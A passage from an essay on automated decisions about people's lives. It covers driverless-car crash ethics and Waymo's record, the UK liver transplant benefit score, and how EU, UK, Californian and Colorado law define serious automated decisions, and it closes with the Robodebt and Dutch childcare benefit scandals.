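Human drivers distribute risk too, mostly without noticing. Ian Walker, a psychologist then at the University of Bath, cycled with a distance sensor and reported in 2007 that drivers passed him about 8.5 centimetres closer on average when he wore a helmet. Other researchers have disputed whether the difference matters for safety. But an engineer who programmed a car to pass helmeted cyclists more closely would have to defend that choice to them, which no individual driver has had to do.

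### Forty million answers and a German rule

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, is the largest study of whom people think a driverless car should hit. Its website showed each visitor 13 scenes in which a driverless car with failed brakes was about to kill somebody. The visitor chose who would die by deciding whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The scenes varied the number of victims and whether they were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or illegally. The researchers compared responses across scenes to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

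The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia. On average, people also spared criminals less often than dogs and favoured executives over homeless people.

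In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. One rule strictly prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes the ban on weighing people by personal features.

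Forbidding the offsetting of victims may seem inconsistent with allowing programming that reduces injuries. One way to reconcile them is to ask what people would accept before a journey, when nobody knows who will be in danger. A setting that lowers everyone's risk doesn't sacrifice anybody, even though some people will still die under it. Of the choices in the cyclist example, only waiting passes this test when compared with passing close. Moving towards the middle halves the cyclist's risk but doubles the risk to car occupants, so a person who only ever cycles has good reason to like that option but a person who only ever drives doesn't.

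The German ban conflicts with what most visitors to the website wanted, at least on age, but that doesn't show the ban is wrong. If popularity settled the matter, cars should also be programmed to save executives over homeless people. The website also made visitors choose a victim and gave them no way to say that age or status shouldn't count. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people chose to treat the potential victims equally. The website's visitors were also volunteers, many of them young, educated men. Awad and colleagues thought regulators needed to know which rules the public would resist, which is a reasonable use of the results. They didn't propose that cars should follow the visitors' preferences.

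A car that hit the older of two pedestrians because of her age would come close to breaking both parts of the rule. It would decide who dies by rating what people are worth.

### Waymo's record

The German commission also held that the authorities should license automated cars only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) gives the best current evidence on this. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A reduction of that size would prevent far more injuries than any rule about choosing between victims could.

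The figures are less informative about deaths. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate we would expect only about three deaths over this distance. A difference of a few deaths could easily be due to chance.

Driverless cars with a good average safety record can also be dangerous in particular situations. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video also showed one trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The restriction covers driverless testing as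 well as the passenger service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that it will last until the company corrects the problems. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

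Waymo said nobody was hurt. The regulator's decision still makes sense, because a road crew in a closed lane has little protection from a car at freeway speed. Even if driverless cars made travel much safer for passengers and lowered the overall injury rate, the crew could fairly object to bearing more of the remaining danger.

The traffic break also complicates Moor's argument that cars people cannot override might be safer. He was thinking of passengers who would drive worse than the computer. Police officers who stop traffic may know about a hazard that no car has detected yet, so even an excellent driverless car should let them overrule it.

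### Who gets the liver

Cars seldom have to choose between identifiable people, but a computer program in the UK ranks patients whenever certain livers become available. It is part of the National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient, mainly by estimated need.

Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), "super-urgent" patients and some other groups come first. For most other adults, a computer program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood test results, and six about the donor and the match. The score is the estimated time the patient would survive with this liver minus the estimated time they would survive without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

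The estimates count survival only over five years. Suppose a man of 62 can expect to live 4.5 of those years with the liver and 1.0 without it, while a woman of 30 can expect 4.8 with it and 2.5 without.

- His score is 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 years.
- Her score is 4.8 − 2.5 = 2.3 years.

He therefore gets the offer. But with the liver, he might live another 12 years and she might live another 35. If we count those years in full and keep the other figures the same, he gains 11 years and she gains more than 32. Under the five-year cap, her score could never exceed 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5, so she couldn't beat him even if the operation were certain to succeed.

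The cap is less perverse than this makes it look. Without the liver he will probably die soon, while she may have time to wait for another. If she gets one six months later, both may live, so giving him the first liver could be the right choice. But that defence fails if somebody older and sicker outranks her every time.

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (2023) gives some reason to worry about this. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 younger patients were waiting 156 days longer than the over-60s. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate as they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation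 Society, pointed out that any change that favoured one group would disadvantage another.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned about the five-year cap in 2015, three years before the scheme started. The developers chose five years because their data went no further, so a limit in the data decided a moral question about how much the later years of a life should count. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups have an expected survival of about 4.5 years with a new liver. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without one, although its designers meant it to measure benefit as well as need.

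Narayanan and colleagues also describe another fault in the original formula. It predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so cancer patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. The formula used separate models for the two groups, so nobody could spot the problem just by reading either model.

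NHS Blood and Transplant revised the estimates behind the score in October 2022. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* says that in May 2023 the organisation also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. The review records an accident in September 2019, when an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, this change altered how many patients appeared on the list for named offers, although no official had decided that those patients' chances should change.

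*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants didn't get worse. The longer record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant found that the figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The pandemic disrupted part of that period, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation is due to the score.

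Doctors still have some power over the result, because the surgeon decides whether to accept a liver. Patients who received named offers got between one and 34 each. But a hospital that accepts a named offer can use the liver only for that patient, not for a younger one. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose case the Financial Times investigated, found that her doctors couldn't override her score and that she couldn't appeal against it.

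In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for changes, including reconsidering the weight given to age and taking account of patients' quality of life. PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease that often appears in early adulthood. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's September 2025 reply to a draft of the official review, the reviewers agreed with much of this. They recommended a simpler score based on need, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor.

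By December 2025 the review was complete, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing its recommendations. Rowe had co-written some of the published criticism of the Transplant Benefit Score. Statisticians were still studying what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The policy in force at the time still used age and the score.

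The score doesn't depend on how a patient became ill, so it isn't a judgement about who deserves a liver. Some people think it should be, because many younger patients were born with their disease while some older ones drank heavily. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers using predictions about patients' behaviour to get more benefit from scarce organs. A program that moved a man down the list because he would probably drink again would come much closer to breaking the judgement clause, even if its designers cared only about how long the liver would last.

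### Strict and loose readings

A loose reading of the clause on killing covers only decisions that aim at somebody's death. On that reading, the clause forbids weapons that select people to kill, but it does not forbid any of the cases in hospitals or on ordinary roads. When a car hits one pedestrian to avoid hitting five, the aim is to save the five, and that aim would be met equally well if the one survived.

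On a strict reading, the clause covers any decision that determines which identifiable person dies, whatever its purpose. It would forbid a car from comparing two pedestrians and steering into one of them. Engineers could comply by making the car brake in its lane without comparing them, though more people might die in some rare crashes. The clause would still allow airbags and ordinary overtaking, because these only change people's chances of dying. If it also forbade changing those chances, it would forbid almost every machine that can hurt anyone.

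The liver scheme is harder to classify. It ranks named people, but someone who misses one offer may get another next week. In most cases she loses a chance of survival, and nobody knows at the time whether that will kill her. The strict reading clearly applies only when the second-ranked patient is too ill to wait for another liver. UNESCO's phrase about life and death decisions covers the scheme more easily, though it allows exceptions. Leo XIV's ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines seems to cover the scheme too, since surgeons can't take a transplanted liver back and give it to someone else.

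The scheme ranks super-urgent patients, who are the most likely to die before another liver arrives, by blood group and how long they have been registered, not by the score. A computer that keeps this queue can settle who dies, so the strict reading would forbid it from making the offers by itself. That seems excessive, because a clerk following the same queue would add nothing. Someone who accepts an automated queue but objects to the Transplant Benefit Score must object to something other than a machine settling who dies, perhaps to a machine weighing one person's remaining years against another's. The lethal clause would need rewriting to express that objection, because it doesn't mention weighing.

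## How laws define a serious decision

Legislators have been trying to write something like the judgement clause for almost fifty years. They can't leave the word "serious" to intuition, because a bank, for example, has to know whether a program is legal before using it. Most of their definitions depend on a decision's effect on people or on the field it belongs to. Few depend on whether the machine is judging someone's conduct or character.

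### From conduct to consequences

France made the earliest attempt. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, called SAFARI, to link people's files across state agencies with a single number. The scandal led to a data protection law in January 1978. Its second article barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Officials and private companies could use such processing in these decisions, but not as the only basis.

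The French law is very close to the judgement clause, because it also defines the decisions it covers as those about how somebody behaves. It was stricter for courts, since the judgement clause lets a machine advise, while a French judge could not base a sentence even partly on a computed personality profile. France still has the ban for courts, in slightly different words.

However, the law set no threshold of importance, so it treated a trivial assessment by a shop the same way as a dismissal from a job. It can also be hard to say whether a program assesses behaviour at all, since a credit score might use both late payments, which are behaviour, and a person's postcode, which isn't.

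The European Union's 1995 data protection directive added a threshold for how serious a decision had to be. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, if the decision had legal effects on them or significantly affected them. It listed performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples of what might be evaluated. The directive had no special rule for courts.

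The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, dropped the requirement that the machine evaluate the person. Article 22 covers any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if its effects are serious enough. European data protection authorities have used speed cameras to explain the difference between automated decisions and profiling. A fine issued automatically from one photograph is an automated decision without profiling, but it would involve profiling if the system tracked a driver's habits and set the fine accordingly. The French law of 1978 would probably not have covered the simple camera, because the camera does not define a profile of the driver.

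### Effects on the person

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision counts as serious if it has a legal effect, such as ending a contract or refusing a benefit, or if it "similarly significantly affects" someone. The second phrase covers decisions that can do as much harm without changing a person's legal rights. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

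This test can cover fields its drafters never thought of, but the same decision may be trivial for one person and ruinous for another. The data protection authorities thought most targeted advertising wouldn't significantly affect anyone, but that it might if a company kept showing ads for high-interest loans to somebody it knew was in financial difficulty. An advertiser whose software picks the audience may not know whether it is targeting people in that position.

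Article 22 has three exceptions. A machine may make the decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it and protects her interests, or when she explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So software can often refuse a loan as long as a person will review the case on request.

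AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to abandon Article 22's general ban. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made the decision, which would remove most of the limit that word sets. The digital rights group EDRi reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the rewrite of Article 22. The governments settled their position on the wider package in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they still had to negotiate. Article 22 stays as it is until those talks finish.

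Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, keeps the test of legal or similarly significant effects but no longer forbids most of the decisions that meet it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The person affected must be given information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

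A narrower ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion. A machine may make these decisions alone only with explicit consent, or where a contract or a law requires it and there is a substantial public interest. So a British bank's software can refuse a woman a loan because of her payment history, but a program that uses medical records to stop a disability benefit needs a stronger justification. The ban depends on how sensitive the data is, although the loan matters more to many people.

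With Parliament's approval, British ministers can also declare that a type of decision does or doesn't have a similarly significant effect, and that an arrangement does or doesn't involve a human meaningfully. This makes the test more predictable for companies, but a future government could declare a whole class of decisions insignificant.

The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision would apparently fall outside this definition if an officer could have intervened, even if she never looked at it.

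LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, points out that human review has two roles in these laws. The rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision, and where they do apply, human review afterwards is one of the safeguards they require. An organisation can therefore avoid the rules or comply with them, largely by choosing whether its staff take part before the decision or review it afterwards.

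### Lists of fields

California and Colorado list the kinds of decision that count as serious. A company can check the list before it buys software, without guessing how badly a refusal would hurt a particular customer.

California's rules apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology for a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. An earlier draft also listed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries, but the regulator removed them. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

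One small exclusion is more relevant to whether machines should judge people than the others on the list. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* that software isn't making a significant decision if it denies someone housing only because nothing is vacant. The applicant still doesn't get housing, but the software hasn't assessed her.

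The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Another firm, Manatt, explains in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* that a decision falls outside them when somebody knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other information, and has authority to change the decision.

Colorado passed a broader law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 but repealed it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. It should apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending legal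 challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's law covers more of the decisions people make with the help of automated systems than California's does. It applies whenever a system's output is more than a negligible factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. If a loan officer considers a score along with everything else in the file, Colorado's law applies and California's rules don't. However, Colorado's law has a long list of exclusions, including fraud prevention, advertising, content moderation, spam filters, calculators, spell-checkers and "low-stakes or routine" decisions.

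Neither state's list includes sentencing or policing, although Weizenbaum's first example of a decision that computers should not make was a judge's. Both laws protect people mainly as consumers, applicants and employees. That limit is reasonable for a consumer law, but it leaves out the judgements that defenders of the rule care about most.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists uses of AI in eight areas as "high-risk" in its Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The courts category covers systems that help judges research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't itself prohibit anything, so this is much weaker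 than the French rule.

The AI Act classifies systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions. A system meant for recruitment is high-risk before anybody has applied for a job, and it stays high-risk even if a recruiter carefully reads every application. Its manufacturer therefore has duties from the start, but the high-risk label is little help in working out whether a machine decided a particular person's case.

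### The type of task

Many programs in a listed field do nothing serious, such as sorting letters at a benefits office. Article 6(3) of the AI Act therefore lets some systems out of Annex III according to the task they perform. The maker has to work through it in this order:

1. It checks whether Annex III lists the intended use. If not, the system isn't high-risk under that annex.
2. It checks whether the system profiles people. If so, the system is always high-risk.
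3. If the system doesn't profile anyone, the maker checks whether it performs one of four kinds of limited task and poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The limited tasks are narrow procedural work, improving something a person has already finished, spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The preamble's examples include detecting duplicate applications, translating documents, and checking whether the marks a teacher has already given depart from her usual pattern, without replacing those marks.

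The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The Act thus reuses the French idea of 1978, but to determine how heavily the EU regulates a system rather than whether a judge may rely on it.

Preparation is the hardest of these categories to define. Almost any score helps prepare somebody's decision, so a broad reading could exempt the systems that Annex III is mainly meant to cover. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, published in May 2026, do not treat a system as merely preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. The guidelines stress that they are not binding, since only the EU's court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

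This reading helps with scores but not omissions. Suppose a program shortens a claimant's file from 80 pages to two and leaves out her doctor's letter. It hasn't recommended anything or evaluated her, but the caseworker won't know about the letter and will probably refuse the claim. Colorado's law has the same difficulty, because it excludes tools that only summarise information for a human, as long as they produce no score or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

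### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly changed the timetable. The duties for systems listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The four limited tasks, the rule on profiling and the list in Annex III stayed the same.

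Even after the duties begin, a system already on the market has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and its maker may go on selling copies of the same model. If the system is for public authorities, its maker and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that introduces a fraud detector in 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for about three years before the high-risk duties apply, while a private employer could keep using an old ranking program indefinitely.

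The Omnibus also made the exemptions under Article 6(3) harder for outsiders to check. Makers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies. If they think it does, they must enter it in an EU database, but they no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons. They must still write a full assessment before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see it. A rejected applicant who finds the system in the public database will learn only which exemption the maker claims, not the reasons for claiming it.

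### Five cases

The tests are easiest to compare when they face the same decisions.

- A spam filter moves a stranger's email to the junk folder.
- A bank's software refuses a loan because of a credit score.
- A program ranks 400 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications.
- A program at a public agency flags a benefit claimant as a probable fraudster.
- A social media platform's software suspends a man's account for hate speech.

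| Case | Effect test (GDPR and UK) | California's list | Colorado's list | EU Annex III | Exempt under Article 6(3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Not covered | Not covered | Excluded by name | Not listed | Doesn't arise |
| Loan refusal | Covered | Covered, but much bank data is exempt | Covered | Listed | No, because scoring is profiling |
| Ranking of applicants | Covered for those nobody considers | Covered for those nobody considers | Covered even if a recruiter considers everyone | Listed | No, because ranking is profiling |
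| Benefit-fraud flag | Covered if it effectively stops payments | Not covered | Probably excluded | Probably listed | Not if it profiles claimants |
| Suspended account | Depends on the harm to the owner | Not covered | Excluded | Not listed | Doesn't arise |

None of the laws restricts spam filters. Marking an email as spam is in a way a judgement that the sender is a nuisance or a swindler, but the harm to him is usually just one unread email.

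They also roughly agree that refusing a loan is serious. California's list includes lending, but the underlying privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many ordinary bank loans may fall outside the state's rules. Colorado lets people correct false information that contributed to a refusal, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A woman with a score of 590 could have the bank correct its records to show that a thief took out a loan in her name, but she couldn't demand a different score just because she thought 590 was unfair.

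The laws differ more clearly on the ranking of job applicants. For the 380 people whose applications nobody reads, the program has effectively made the decision, and after the SCHUFA ruling an employer could hardly claim otherwise under the GDPR. The recruiter studies the other 20 applications and decides on those. Colorado's law covers all 400 people, because the ranking affected everybody's chances. The judgement clause would probably give the same result as the GDPR, since it allows advice. But the 20 may still care a lot that the recruiter saw their rank before reading their letters.

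Of the five decisions, the benefit-fraud flag may do the most damage, because it can leave a family without income and amounts to an accusation of dishonesty. Yet California's rules don't cover it, because they apply to businesses and don't list benefits. Colorado lists benefits but excludes technology for preventing fraud, though a court might confine that exclusion to controls that the law requires. It's also uncertain whether a public agency counts as a "person doing business in Colorado".

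Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the flag's status depends on what happens next. If payments stop automatically, the claimant suffers a legal effect and the article applies. A national law can still authorise the decision, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible purpose. If an official investigates with an open mind, the flag is closer to advice. Whether Annex III of the EU's AI Act covers the system doesn't depend on the official's state of mind. The annex lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, which would seem to include most detectors of benefit fraud. Its exemption for software that detects financial fraud appears only in the entry about credit.

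Whether suspending an account meets the effect test depends on how its owner uses it, since a plumber may lose the page that brings in all his customers and a teenager only some jokes. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam applied Article 22 to the platform X, whose software had secretly limited the reach of Danny Mekić's account after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse images. The court gave weight to his professional use of the account. That would have made no difference under a list like California's, which doesn't include social media.

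A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, fills part of this gap. Software may still suspend an account before a person reviews the case, but platforms other than the smallest must give reasons for the suspension and handle complaints about it under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone.

Of the five, the suspension is perhaps the most openly moral judgement, since calling a post hate speech condemns what the man did. The loan refusal is mostly a prediction about money. All of the laws cover the loan, at least in part, but the American lists and Annex III don't cover the suspension. Even the French law of 1978 probably wouldn't have covered it, because software that reads a single post doesn't define anyone's personality. These laws sort decisions by stakes and by field, so enforcing the judgement clause means either adding a test for moral content or accepting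 that the law will protect people from something other than moral judgement.

Article 22 doesn't mention moral judgement, so defenders of the judgement clause can't cite it as proof that Europe has adopted the clause. The omission may be reasonable, because people who lose their homes through a bad calculation need protection whether or not it involved a moral judgement about them.

### Forbidding a decision or regulating it

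Both American laws treat some decisions as serious but still let machines make them. California requires businesses to give notice beforehand and to explain on request how they used the technology. People can also opt out, but a business may offer an appeal to a human instead. It can also refuse the opt-out for many hiring decisions if the program works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Colorado requires notice, then a plain explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could easily argue that reviewing so many decisions isn't commercially reasonable, and only the state's attorney general can sue it under this law.

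The GDPR forbids some automated decisions, with exceptions. Britain now forbids them only when they use sensitive data or rely on a new legal ground, which covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. The AI Act's high-risk category imposes duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them, but it does not ban anything by itself.

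This difference matters more for some objections than for others. A notice and a competent appeal may deal with much of the worry that machines make mistakes, and they cost less than having a person decide every case. They do little to address Susienka's view that a person should bear the weight of the decision in the first place. An appeal also protects only those who use it, and people who are ill, frightened or short of time may not.

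The AI Act contains a few outright bans, which have applied since February 2025, and two of them concern judgements about people. One covers social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The other forbids AI systems that rely solely on a profile or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An officer's approval doesn't make such a prediction lawful, because the ban depends on what the prediction is based on. Police may still use AI to support an officer's own assessment if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

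## Why the line is hard to draw in systems now in use

Adding a test for moral content to these laws would still leave part of the judgement clause undefined. The clause exempts trivial judgements, and "trivial" has three common meanings. A judgement may be trivial because little depends on it, because everyone who knows the facts would agree with it, or because it has no moral content. Often a judgement is trivial in one of these senses but not in another.

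| Judgement | Low stakes? | Uncontested answer? | No moral content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game mutes a player for typing a banned word | Yes | Yes | No |
| A classroom robot decides which of two children started a squabble | Usually | No | No |
| A court convicts a murderer who confessed on camera | No | Yes | No |
| A cash machine refuses to pay out from an empty account | Usually | Yes | Yes |
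| A program estimates whether a patient will survive an operation | No | No | Yes |

The exemption for trivial judgements depends on what "trivial" means. If it means that the answer is uncontested, a machine would be allowed to convict a murderer, which few defenders of the clause would accept. If it means that the stakes are low, a robot would be allowed to settle any number of children's squabbles. If it means that the judgement has no moral content, the exemption has no effect, because the clause covers only moral judgements.

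A cautious defender could require both low stakes and an answer nobody disputes, which would allow the game's filter but not the robot or a machine judge. Organisations that automate decisions, however, tend to argue that the decisions have no moral content. They describe a program as matching records or doing arithmetic, which would mean it isn't judging anyone.

### Cash machines and bartenders

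Sharkey argues that a decision needs moral competence when the situation is ambiguous, the decision requires understanding the social context, and there is no single correct answer. A cash machine's job has none of these features. It should pay out the amount the customer asked for, and it can check her balance without knowing anything else about her. Moor once used the cash machine as an example of a machine that acts ethically in a limited sense, because its program makes it pay the right sum, but Sharkey doubts that there is anything ethical to decide. An autopilot doesn't need moral competence by her test either, because it deals with physical surroundings rather than a social situation.

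Her robot teacher clearly needs moral competence, because it has to tell whether two shouting children are fighting or playing. The bartending robot's job is mostly mechanical, and pouring a whisky takes no moral understanding. But a customer who asks for his fifth may be drunk, or he may seem sober and be about to drive home. Refusing him may also humiliate him in front of his friends.

Engineers could make the bartender's job look like the cash machine's by programming the robot to stop serving a customer after four drinks. Anyone could check the count, and keeping it takes no social understanding. But the robot would then be counting drinks instead of judging whether the customer has had enough, and four may be far too many for a small woman who hasn't eaten.

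Sharkey limits her argument to robots that have to interpret a social situation as it happens. She thinks a medical program is quite different if people give it information beforehand, and she does not address automated decisions in general. The difference is smaller than it looks, since an office system often needs no social understanding only because its designers have replaced a question about people with one about records. Governments have done serious harm by making this substitution, sometimes even when the program answered the question about records perfectly.

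### Small error rates

Suppose a government runs 100 million payment checks a year and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, wrongly block a payment. An engineer could reasonably call a program that is right 99.9% of the time excellent, and each mistake may be a nuisance that one phone call can fix. But whoever accepts that error rate makes a serious decision about 100,000 people, even if no single check is serious.

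Human clerks with the same error rate would block just as many payments, but their mistakes would tend to be scattered, since one clerk might misread a date and another might mix up two names. A program repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same position, so its errors may all fall on one kind of person.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid benefits from people who had to report their income every fortnight. Its errors affected people with irregular earnings. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the government divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what she had reported.

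A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then leave her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year would be A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight when averaged over 26 fortnights. The scheme would therefore treat her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

The arithmetic is correct, but an average doesn't show when a person earned the money. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that averaging assumes steady earnings all year. Steady earnings are unlikely for people without regular full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

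Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some borrowed money or emptied their pension savings to pay. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the official inquiry heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The inquiry found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and broke social security law, as summarised in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

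IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who says that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. The program's central step was simple arithmetic, dividing by 26. Anyone who wants the judgement clause to prevent another Robodebt has to count even a program this simple as a machine making a judgement.

### Where a flag leads

Even a score that officials use only to choose which files to open has serious consequences when it determines whom they investigate or whose application nobody reads.

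The Dutch tax authority used a program to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) classes the program as self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked based on experience. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that one of the program's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and formally a high score had no other effect.

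Checking one group more often than another can make it seem riskier than it is. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each make mistakes on 10% of their forms. If officials check half the forms from the first group and a twentieth from the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and five in the second. A program that learns from those totals, without allowing for how many forms officials checked, will rate the first group ten times as risky and send officials even more of that group's forms.

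A closer check of a parent's form could do serious harm because the repayment rule was harsh. For years, the authority demanded back a whole year's benefit from parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, even if the shortfall was small. Parents who made the same mistake could lose nothing if nobody checked their forms.

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most had low incomes, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes a mother who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

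AI was only part of the cause. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the risk model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal (translated from Dutch). The model helped pick the victims, but the all-or-nothing rule set how much they had to repay, and officials enforced that rule.

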